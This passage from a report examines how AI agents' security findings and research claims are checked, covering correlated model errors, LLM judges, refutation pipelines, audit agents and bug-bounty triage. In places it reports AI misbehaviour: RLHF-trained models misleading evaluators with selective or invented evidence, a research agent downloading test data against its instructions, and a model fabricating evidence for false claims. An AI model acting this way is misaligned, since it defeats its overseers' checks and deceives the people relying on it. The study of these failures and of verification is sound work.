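| All three pass it | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| All ten of ten pass it | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When reviewers make the same errors, the last seven add almost nothing. For instance, if a safeguard in another file protects line 88 of the shop's program, every reviewer who opens only `orders/search.py` will wrongly confirm the finding.

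The detector from the first section reported 18 true findings and about 100 false ones. If the three reviewers kept every true finding, its precision would rise to 96% with independent errors but only 64% with shared errors. Requiring all reviewers to agree also loses true findings. If each reviewer independently passes 90% of them, all three reviewers would pass 73%, and all of ten reviewers would pass only 35%.

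Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

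Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models, like people, would agree on them more often than if they chose at random. But a group of reviewers will still miss a mistake they all find tempting, whatever the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote got many of these wrong because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

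Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges, which is closer to checking findings. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared its choices with reference answers. They then calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. In the imaginary example above, a false finding fools any two given reviewers with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111, so the correlation is

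(0.111 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.44

The example is not extreme. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and their average correlation was 0.56. Each of these judges was right 91% to 93% of the time. Across the six leading models in the study, choosing another company's model made hardly any difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

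Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three leading judges have a correlation of 0.56, so they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent ones. A group of ten smaller judges, with a correlation of 0.21, counts as about 3.5. This effective number describes how precisely the judges' average verdict measures something, so it doesn't predict how accurate their vote will be. Leading models shared few errors with small open-weight ones (a correlation of 0.07), and mixing the two raised the effective number to 3.8. However, the small models also made more mistakes, and the mixed group of eleven voted correctly 91.5% of the time on the same test, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges.

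### Repeated runs

Running the same agent again is the simplest cross-check. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes a test with a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part that shares files over a network, and let the kernel use a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 the relevant 3,300 lines of code and the same instructions 100 times. The results were:

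- 8 runs found the flaw.
- 66 runs concluded that there was no bug.
- 28 reports were false.

These figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain why. Perhaps some runs reported more than one flaw.

A majority vote would have rejected the real flaw, because 66 runs said there was no bug and only 8 found it. Smaller votes do badly too. If each run finds the flaw with a probability of 8%, the chance that at least two of three runs find it is

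3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

That is worse than a single run. Keeping every finding from three runs, without a vote, would include the flaw about 22% of the time (1 − 0.92³). A majority vote makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely, so it usually discards a true finding that an agent makes in fewer than half of its runs.

Repeated runs are therefore useful for searching, but someone then has to check all the reports. In Heelan's test, 28 of the 36 reports a reviewer would have to read, or 78%, were false. Agarwal cites a false-positive rate of about 28% for this test, which is roughly the share of all runs that produced a false report.

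A team could also rank the reported flaws by how many runs mention each one. This would work if the false reports were scattered over many supposed flaws, but Heelan doesn't say whether they were. His second experiment shows the risk of requiring a minimum number of runs. He gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times, and only one run found the known flaw. He puts the ratio of true to false reports in this experiment at about 1 to 50. Among the other results, he noticed a report of a similar flaw in the code that logs a user off, which was real and which he hadn't known about. He mentions only one report of this flaw, so a rule that two runs must agree would probably have discarded it.

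Newer models still give inconsistent results. ZeroPath, a security vendor, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. With good prompts and tools, the model found up to a quarter of them, but it also raised many false alarms, and its results varied from run to run.

### Judges that accept too much

In Heelan's test, each run had to find the flaw from scratch. A judge has an easier task, since it already has the finding and only has to decide whether it is true. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges. The models first wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those sets took an estimated 200 hours.

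Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked good anyway, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly these rates would be right in

0.96 × 92.5% + 0.25 × 7.5% ≈ 91% of cases

Such a judge would be of little use for security findings, most of which may be false. It would keep about 17 of the detector's 18 true findings and 75 of its 100 false ones, raising precision from 15% to 19%.

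A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four judges object. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge at spotting errors, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues used labelled data to set the threshold of four, so another team would need labelled examples to set its own.

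Labelled examples have another use. If a judge accepts a share a of true findings and rejects a share r of false ones, and a share g of all findings is true, then the judge accepts

P = a × g + (1 − r) × (1 − g)

A team that knows a and r can solve this for g and so estimate the precision of an agent whose findings nobody has checked. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 models and all 14 judges at once. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto. The method assumes that a judge treats every agent's output the same way, and it doesn't identify which findings are false. When the judge is lenient, a small change in its acceptance rate also changes the estimate considerably. With a = 0.96 and r = 0.25, an acceptance rate of 78% gives an estimated precision of about 14%, while 80% gives about 24%.

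These results all come from one task, and most of the models are from 2024. Kim and colleagues offer one explanation for leniency that would also apply to newer models. When they used one model's answers to grade another's, the grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Grading models overrated weaker models in general, and often overrated models from their own company even more.

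### Reviewers who must refute

A team can counter leniency by telling the reviewer to prove the finding wrong and by hiding the first agent's argument. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why seeing an argument may be harmful. In the study, GPT-4.1 wrote false news claims and invented supporting evidence, which it revised over several rounds until the evidence seemed credible. Other models rated how believable the claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. The invented evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.9 to 3.9. A fluent account of an attack could have a similar effect, although a code reviewer, unlike the models rating news claims, can open the file in question.

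Hiding the argument has a cost. A reviewer who knows only that the shop's name box lets visitors run SQL has to rediscover line 88 and may reject a true finding because it misses the route. Agarwal therefore gives different reviewers different amounts of information in Refute-or-Promote, the system he describes in his April 2026 paper of that name. Before the review, it collects past vulnerabilities in the target and similar software, and looks for code that has changed often. Several agents then search separate parts of the code, and each must say why its own finding might not be exploitable. Every candidate then goes through four stages:

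| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real; two try to refute it and see only the claim |
| B | Two agents argue for the flaw and three against it; one refuter sees everything so far, one sees only the claim, and one is a stronger model with a selective summary |
| C | An agent runs a test of the flaw, and refuters reassess its severity |
| D | At least one model from another family sees a short summary and the relevant places in the code, and gives its own critique |

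A candidate survives stage A only if neither refuter finds an objection based on the code and the advocate describes a plausible attack, so any one of the three can veto it. In stage C, the refuters lowered the severity in 8 of the 9 cases that Agarwal measured.

Agarwal used changing versions of the system on seven targets over 31 days. The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidate vulnerabilities, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and stage B removed about 42% of the rest. These rates would leave 37 candidates after stage B, and about 36 survived the whole process, which is inconsistent with the five or so rejections that Agarwal attributes to stage D alone. The counts don't form a single sequence because he merged several batches of candidates after the fact, and some batches added new candidates at later stages.

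He considers the results from the two later targets, lcms2 and wolfSSL, more reliable because the procedure had largely settled by then. wolfSSL still led to at least one new rule, after the test that detected its own computation. The agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates from these two targets.

A high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right, since a system that rejects everything would score 100%. Findings that outsiders accepted are better evidence. The project led to four CVE numbers, two of them for the file-system library libfuse, and to eight other security-related fixes that maintainers merged. Agarwal spent about $250 on this, not counting his own time.

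### When every reviewer is wrong

The project also produced an example of a shared error. Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL, run before he made testing compulsory, used more than 80 agents. They reported that an attacker could decrypt messages with a Bleichenbacher attack, in which the attacker sends many altered versions of an encrypted message and watches how the program responds. If the response reveals whether the decrypted data has the right format, the attacker can gradually work out the secret. Ten agents assigned to review the finding, one of them a stronger model, all wrongly confirmed it.

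The agents had wrongly assumed that data in the right format always contains the real key to the message, even when the message has been altered. An altered message that happens to have the right format yields a wrong key, which fails a later check. Data in the wrong format fails in the same way, so the attacker learns nothing. A separate agent with no knowledge of the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding.

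Adding reviewers or hiding the first agent's argument would probably not have helped, because a model can easily make the same assumption on its own. In a similar case with wolfSSL, three agents read the same specification and all got the byte order wrong. A stronger model that started fresh noticed the mistake.

Unanimous rejections can be wrong too. The agents dismissed an overflow in lcms2's `CubeSize()` function because the only known input that triggered it was so large. The finding was kept because Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search the possible dimensions for a smaller input. The reviewers had all relied on the same incomplete fact, and none of them had been asked to question it. Agarwal suggests automating this step by sending every unanimous rejection to a fresh agent that must argue for the finding, but he hasn't tested the idea.

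The three unanimous mistakes Agarwal documents support his decision to require a test even when every reviewer agrees. But his conclusion that unanimity by itself shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in a finding goes too far as a general rule. He doesn't count how often unanimous verdicts were right, and in the example with shared errors, agreement among three reviewers still raises precision from 15% to 64%.

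On libfuse, OpenAI's Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude models had approved, and three bugs that those models had missed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model family, since any extra reviewer might find something new. The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that the benefit has limits.

The project's design makes it hard to tell which parts of the system work. Agarwal ran it alone, using his own expertise to choose targets and overrule agents, and nobody has repeated it independently. He changed the procedure during the project and assigned most rejections to stages afterwards. He also didn't do an ablation, removing one part at a time to measure its effect. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the roughly 135 rejected candidates for real flaws. The `CubeSize()` case shows that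 wrong rejections happen, but not how often.

### Agents that filter scanner alerts

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They studied agents that check alerts from static-analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Their main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate flaw. At least one of four scanners raised an alert on 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs. Three of the scanners agreed on more than half of these false alarms, so shared errors aren't unique to language models.

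The researchers tested three models. Each either answered a single prompt or worked within one of three agent frameworks, software that lets a model open files and use tools. The table gives the share of safe programs that still had an alert after filtering. Before filtering, that share was 98.3%.

| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
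| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent removed the most false alarms, so Xiong and Zhang also ran this combination on the programs with real flaws. It wrongly dismissed 314 of the 1,411, or 22%. If the same rates applied to the detector from the first section, about 14 true and 6 false findings would remain. Precision would rise from 15% to 69%, and recall would fall from 90% to 70%.

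The wrong dismissals were concentrated in a few types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
| Mixing of trusted and untrusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

An agent can judge an injection alert by following the visitor's text through the code. Judging a cryptography alert requires knowing which methods are still safe and what the program uses them for. The agent sometimes dismissed cryptography alerts as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. A team could let an agent dismiss injection alerts and send cryptography alerts to a person, but these rates come from small artificial programs and may not hold elsewhere.

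The choice of model made a large difference in real Java projects. Xiong and Zhang randomly sampled 50 alerts from CodeQL, one of the scanners, and judged 31 false and 19 accurate. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and exclude failed runs.

| Model and setup | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single prompt | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 |
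| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, single prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

According to the study's summary, agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms in this sample. GPT-5 with OpenHands achieved that figure, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws, so it was dismissing most alerts of either kind. The sample is small, and one person labelled nearly all of it, but the gap between 0 of 19 and 12 of 18 is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

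A further test suggests that agents can do better than a single prompt because they search step by step, and not simply because they have more code to read. The test used 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, based on code changes made after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. With SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed 1 of 28 accurate alerts. With a single prompt, it removed only 8 false alarms. Xiong and Zhang then added to the prompt exactly the files that the agent had opened, and the model still removed only 8. When they instead stopped the agent from opening other files, it removed 10.

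The task was easier than it sounds because at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were claims that a variable was unused, which an agent can refute by finding a place where the program uses it. The alerts that Xiong and Zhang filtered also came from conventional scanners. When a language model writes the finding, a reviewer model may have the same weakness that caused the error.

Access to more code and tools can also lead a reviewer to confirm a false alarm because it found a different problem. In 145 cases on the Java benchmark, DeepSeek Chat correctly dismissed a false alarm when it answered a single prompt, but confirmed it when working with SWE-agent. It had often noticed another problem, such as an error message that revealed too much, and treated it as evidence for the original alert. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same kind of mistake with some cryptography alerts. A form with a separate field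 for other problems might help, since the reviewer could report them without confirming the false alarm, but Xiong and Zhang didn't test one.

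## What human reviewers catch in experiments

After programs and models have checked a finding, a person often has to decide whether to act on it. How many errors that person catches depends partly on whether they have only the finished report, the report and the trace, or both plus a model that searches the trace for them. Researchers can measure the difference by planting errors in a document and counting how many of them reviewers report.

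### An hour with an agent's paper

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a paper about an agent's research. Their system, also called DiscoveryAgent, investigates one hypothesis per round and saves every query, result and version of its code. Separate models, called audit agents, can search these records and answer a scientist's questions about them.

The paper described the first five rounds of a run that tried to predict how mutations affect proteins. Language models proposed 75 false statements to insert and rated how hard each would be to spot. The researchers removed duplicates, statements rated easy, and those that nobody could realistically find in the time available, which left 36. They gave eight people the same paper, containing all 36 errors, and randomly assigned four people to each group.

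| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | Yes | Yes |
| Saved records of the run | No | Yes |
| AI tools | Forbidden; keyword search allowed | Audit agent |
| Time limit | One hour, self-timed | One hour, self-timed |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 of 36 | 3.5 of 36 |

Queen and colleagues describe this result as "14x more valid errors" in one place and as nine times the proportion of matching findings in another. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things:

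- Errors found per person: 3.5 / 0.25 = 14
- Share of reported findings that match an inserted error: (14/33) / (1/21) ≈ 8.9

The first ratio is larger because the audit group also reported 1.57 times as many findings (33/21), and 1.57 × 8.9 ≈ 14.

Both ratios depend on a single match in the code group. A second match would have halved them, and with none they would be undefined. If the matches were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the factor of 14 would run from about 2 to about 590. That interval is too narrow, because one skilled reviewer can account for several matches. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even if everyone in the audit group beat everyone in the code group, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time (2 in 70). The audit group probably did have a real advantage, but eight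 people are too few to show how large it is.

A finding counted as "valid" if it matched one of the inserted errors. GPT-5.6 Sol did the matching without knowing which group each finding came from. It checked each finding five times and gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54, so the matching looks reliable. But a finding that matches no inserted error could still describe a real flaw in the agent's paper. The audit group's 42% (14 of 33) is therefore not its precision, and the code group's other 20 findings weren't necessarily wrong.

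Even with the full records and an assistant to search them, the average reviewer found only about one in ten of the inserted errors. Together, the four people in the audit group found at most 14 of the 36 errors (39%), assuming no two of them found the same one.

### The records or the assistant?

The audit group had both the saved records and an assistant, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Separating their effects would take two more groups: one with the saved records but no assistant, and one with an assistant that could read only the paper and code. The second group would be closer to real review, because almost anyone who reviews code in 2026 can ask a coding agent to read it, which the comparison group was not allowed to do.

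The choice of errors may also have widened the gap. Each inserted error misrepresented something in the code, the agent's logs or both. Where only the logs contained the true value, the code group may have had no way to find the error.

A second test by Queen and colleagues comes closer to separating the two advantages, though only for models. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating an effect, changing a sample size or removing a caveat. A model then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims. With the full records, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 96.5%. F1, which Liu and colleagues also used for citations, here combines the precision and recall of the model's flags.

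The reported F1 of about 96% corresponds to roughly one missed error and one false alarm per 50 claims, half of them wrong. An auditor that flagged 25 of those claims and was right about 24 would have a precision and a recall of 96%. When the same model had only the report, its F1 fell to 27%. Flagging all 50 claims would give an F1 of 67%. The model probably did worse than that because it often answered "uncertain", which didn't count as a detection.

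For a model, then, most of the improvement came from access to the records. People may not benefit as much from the records alone, because they can't search thousands of log entries in an hour.

Half of the claims in the test were false, and the score would be lower on a report with fewer errors. If only 5% of the claims were false, an auditor that catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones would have a precision of about 56% and an F1 of about 71%.

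How the records are organised also seems to matter. Queen and colleagues repeated the test with reports and records from two other systems, a research agent called Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent, and the auditors did worse on both. The falsified version of one Kosmos report raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file that held the true value. With the coding agent, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The evidence for this was spread across the records of several experiments.

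Each system's reports had different claims and falsifications, so some of the gap could come from DiscoveryAgent's reports having errors that were easier to catch. The researchers checked for this using difficulty ratings from other models, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained. However, the researchers also developed DiscoveryAgent.

### What reviewers find in a manuscript alone

Scientific journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors for decades, and those reviewers usually see neither code nor data. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report that reviewers miss most planted errors and improve little with training, and argue that human review is therefore a lower bar than people assume. Their own groups of agents had worked on optimisation theory and physical science for a few weeks and produced more results than the two could read.

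The evidence for the first half of that claim comes from three trials, all with reviewers for medical journals. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) ran one, and Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) ran another using an invented manuscript. In the largest, at the *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training, as reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), by Schroter, Black and colleagues, then analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had noticed.

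| Trial | Reviewers | Errors inserted | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major errors | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major errors | 2.6 to 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

Reviewers missed some serious errors. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

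The *BMJ* trial used three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, the researchers took articles that had already been accepted and added flaws to them. The flaw reviewers noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it, compared with over 60% of those who did. This might mean that careful reviewers find more and therefore reject more, or that reviewers write down only what they need to justify a decision. A journal reviewer has to make a recommendation to an editor but needn't list every fault, so these trials may understate what people could find if asked for a complete list.

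Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. In the *BMJ* trial, as summarised by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on peer review, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four training trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports. Those trials differed a lot from one another, though, and a better-written report doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

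None of the training in these studies involved AI agents, so a short course on typical agent failures, such as reporting a real number from the wrong run, could work better or worse.

The 29% from the *BMJ* trial and the code group's 0.7% (0.25 of 36) aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that agents' papers are forty times harder to review. Queen and colleagues removed every error that a model had rated easy, and their reviewers had one hour for 36 errors. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on average on a paper with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers can also find a flaw in how a trial assigned its patients by reading the text, but they often have to run the code or open the logs to find a changed number.

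### Wrong answers that nobody planted

Models also make errors of their own, and these may be harder to spot than planted ones if training has selected for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

The study tested models on questions about long passages of text and on programming problems. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs.

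On the reading task, models had learned to defend false answers by citing evidence selectively from the passage or inventing it. Their faulty programs tended to pass evaluators' simple tests and were harder to read than before. Nobody had asked for this behavior, but training for human approval rewards an error that people overlook as much as a correct answer.

These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time and no trace. With more time or a program to look up the quotations, they would presumably have caught more errors. But someone reviewing a queue of agents' findings at a few minutes each works under much the same conditions, so the study is a good reason not to treat a low rejection rate as a sign of quality. A team that trains its agent on which findings its reviewers accept could produce the same effect.

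### When the assistant is wrong

Detection is the share of errors that a reviewer notices. An assistant that finds errors can also cause them if the reviewer over-trusts it. Over-trust means accepting wrong advice that the reviewer would have doubted when working alone, or not looking at all because the assistant reported no problem.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors alone, and an assistant that catches 50%. If their misses are independent and the reviewer keeps looking, the two together catch

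1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

If the reviewer looks only at what the assistant flags, they catch at most 50%, which is worse than having no assistant.

To measure over-trust, an experiment needs some advice that the researchers know to be wrong and a group that gets no advice. The study by Queen and colleagues wasn't designed to measure over-trust, but two details are reassuring. People in the audit group reported about as many unmatched findings as people in the code group (4.75 and 5 per person), so the assistant didn't obviously lead them to pass on many false alarms. One participant also disputed an inconsistency that the audit agent had flagged, pointed to a figure in the paper, and got the agent to withdraw the claim. It is still unknown how often an audit agent wrongly told someone that a passage was fine. This could have happened many times, since the average reviewer missed more than 30 inserted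 errors.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with management consultants, provides evidence that wrong advice can leave people worse off. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, consultants who had a language model completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work on tasks within the model's abilities. On a task just outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without the model. They could not easily tell which kind of task they had.

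Those consultants were solving problems rather than checking someone else's findings, so the 19 points don't carry over to security analysts or code reviewers. An equivalent test would show analysts the same alerts with a correct verdict from a model, a wrong one or none. A company could run a small version by planting a few findings it knows are false in its normal queue, each with a confident approval from a model. It would learn whether its reviewers read the evidence or the approval. It would also lose some goodwill among reviewers, and it would have to remove the planted findings before anyone acted on them.

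### What staff accept in their normal work

Most organisations don't plant errors to test their reviewers, so they know only how often reviewers approve an agent's work. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt et al., 2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. The agent it evaluates searches databases and the web for signs that a medical researcher's work has had practical effects, such as a clinical guideline or a patent, and gives a source for each. In July 2026, two staff members at the University of Illinois Chicago whose job includes working with such records independently reviewed all 507 of the agent's findings about ten researchers.

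Both accepted 81.7% of the findings, in a few cases after an edit. They took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, while the university estimates that compiling one record by hand takes 15 hours. The most common reason for rejection was a weak source:

| Main reason | Rejected findings |
|---|---|
| Weak source | 33 |
| Not a completed impact | 22 |
| Researcher's role too small | 16 |
| No source given | 8 |
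| Wrong category | 8 |
| Broken or mismatched link | 4 |
| Irrelevant | 2 |

The 81.7% is the share of findings that staff accepted, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. One reason for doubt is that staff spent around 19 seconds on each of the about 45 findings in a typical record, although the procedure required them to open the source every time. That may be enough time to confirm that a grant exists, but it is very little for deciding whether a policy document really relied on someone's research.

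How often the two reviewers disagreed is another reason. At least one of them rejected 93 findings, but they agreed on only 31 of these. Their verdicts still matched for 88% of all findings, which sounds high. Since both accepted most of what they saw, however, chance alone would produce about 79% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

(0.878 − 0.785) / (1 − 0.785) ≈ 0.43

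A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an average kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers who judge the same manuscript. The staff agreed more closely than that, but one of them alone would often have decided differently from the other.

These counts allow a rough guess at what both reviewers missed. Together they made 124 rejections. If each made 62, then each also rejected exactly half of what the other had rejected. A reviewer who catches half of the unusable findings and rejects 62 implies a total of

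62 / 0.5 = 124

At least one of the two reviewers caught 93 unusable findings, so about 31 more would have passed both, assuming their misses were independent. If some bad findings look convincing to everyone, the true number is higher. But some rejections were matters of taste, such as whether ordinary patient care counts as an "impact", and the estimate treats those as faults too.

Expert reviewers can reject work for the more basic reason that it makes no real progress on its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the same starting points as two human teams that were preparing conference papers. The agent had six days, a computing budget and no scientific help. It did substantial engineering and wrote two papers. The human teams judged that neither paper made real progress and rejected both.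 A repeat of one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a rate, and rejecting a paper isn't the same as counting its errors. Unlike ordinary reviewers, the original authors had spent months on the same question and knew what an answer would have to look like, which gave them an advantage but may also have made them harder to please. The case shows a kind of fault that planted errors don't cover, in which a paper as a whole achieves nothing even though every statement in it agrees with the logs.

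Two other studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise suggest that people and agents notice different things. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had agents review 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems in the code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in manuscripts that an automated review had accepted.

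### How far planted errors resemble real ones

When researchers plant errors, they know the total, which they need to calculate the share that reviewers found. But how they make the errors affects the result in several ways.

Queen and colleagues planted errors by changing statements in a paper that described the run, so each error contradicted something in the code or logs. A reviewer can find such errors by comparing the paper with those records. But when an agent makes a confident error, it can record the mistake faithfully at every step, so the comparison may not reveal it. The main faults in Fujimura's five drafts were of this kind, and re-running the code reproduced them exactly.

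Researchers also choose which errors to keep. Removing errors that are easy to catch lowers the detection rate, while removing nearly impossible ones raises it. A different selection from the same 75 proposals could have given quite different detection rates for both groups.

The density of errors also affects whether reviewers catch them. A paper with 36 errors offers many chances to find one, and a reviewer who finds a few becomes suspicious. Someone who has just read fifty sound findings has less reason to examine the next one closely.

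The work on DiscoveryAgent turned up real faults of a kind missing from the planted ones. In one early run, an audit agent traced a set of stored predictions to a file of test data that the research agent had downloaded against its instructions. The researchers went back to the last clean version, tightened the restrictions and continued. A search of the records can expose such a breach, but few people would have suspected it from reading the paper.

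In a study of immune cells, the agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that descend from a common ancestor by duplication. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as one family. Sharing those letters doesn't mean that genes share an ancestor, and the mistake undermined the conclusion of the whole round. An audit afterwards revealed the rule, but recognizing that it made no sense required knowledge of biology. An economist who worked with the agent on insurance prices had to keep correcting a subtler problem, its tendency to claim causes where the data could only support a description.

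Detection rates for real errors of this sort are scarce because someone first has to establish the truth. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in actual reports on randomised trials. This is somewhat less than the quarter to a third identified in the experiments with planted errors. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a missing detail is harder to notice than a false one.

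Even a careful human audit can contain mistakes, so it is an imperfect standard for judging an agent's work. In *Automating Reproducibility Checks Using Large Language Models*, Inbar and Tannenbaum (2026) compared an agent's verdicts on 340 statistical claims with those of a human audit. The verdicts agreed on 86% of the claims, and a third check that settled the rest found mistakes by both the agent and the audit.

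## What happened in vulnerability triage, 2025 to 2026

Some security teams and companies publish counts of the vulnerability reports they handle. These counts include thousands of findings that agents made or helped make. A report counts as "valid" if somebody accepted it, and organisations differ in what they accept.

### curl's bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data, and it runs on billions of devices. In April 2019 the project began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that connects independent researchers with companies and open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, later counted 477 reports, of which 73 (15.4%) described real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer, and his posts are the fullest public account of what AI did to one project's reports.

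At first the reports got much worse. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be real, compared with one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. One fabricated report, from May 2025, described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included a proof of concept and debugger output. The function it named didn't exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it.

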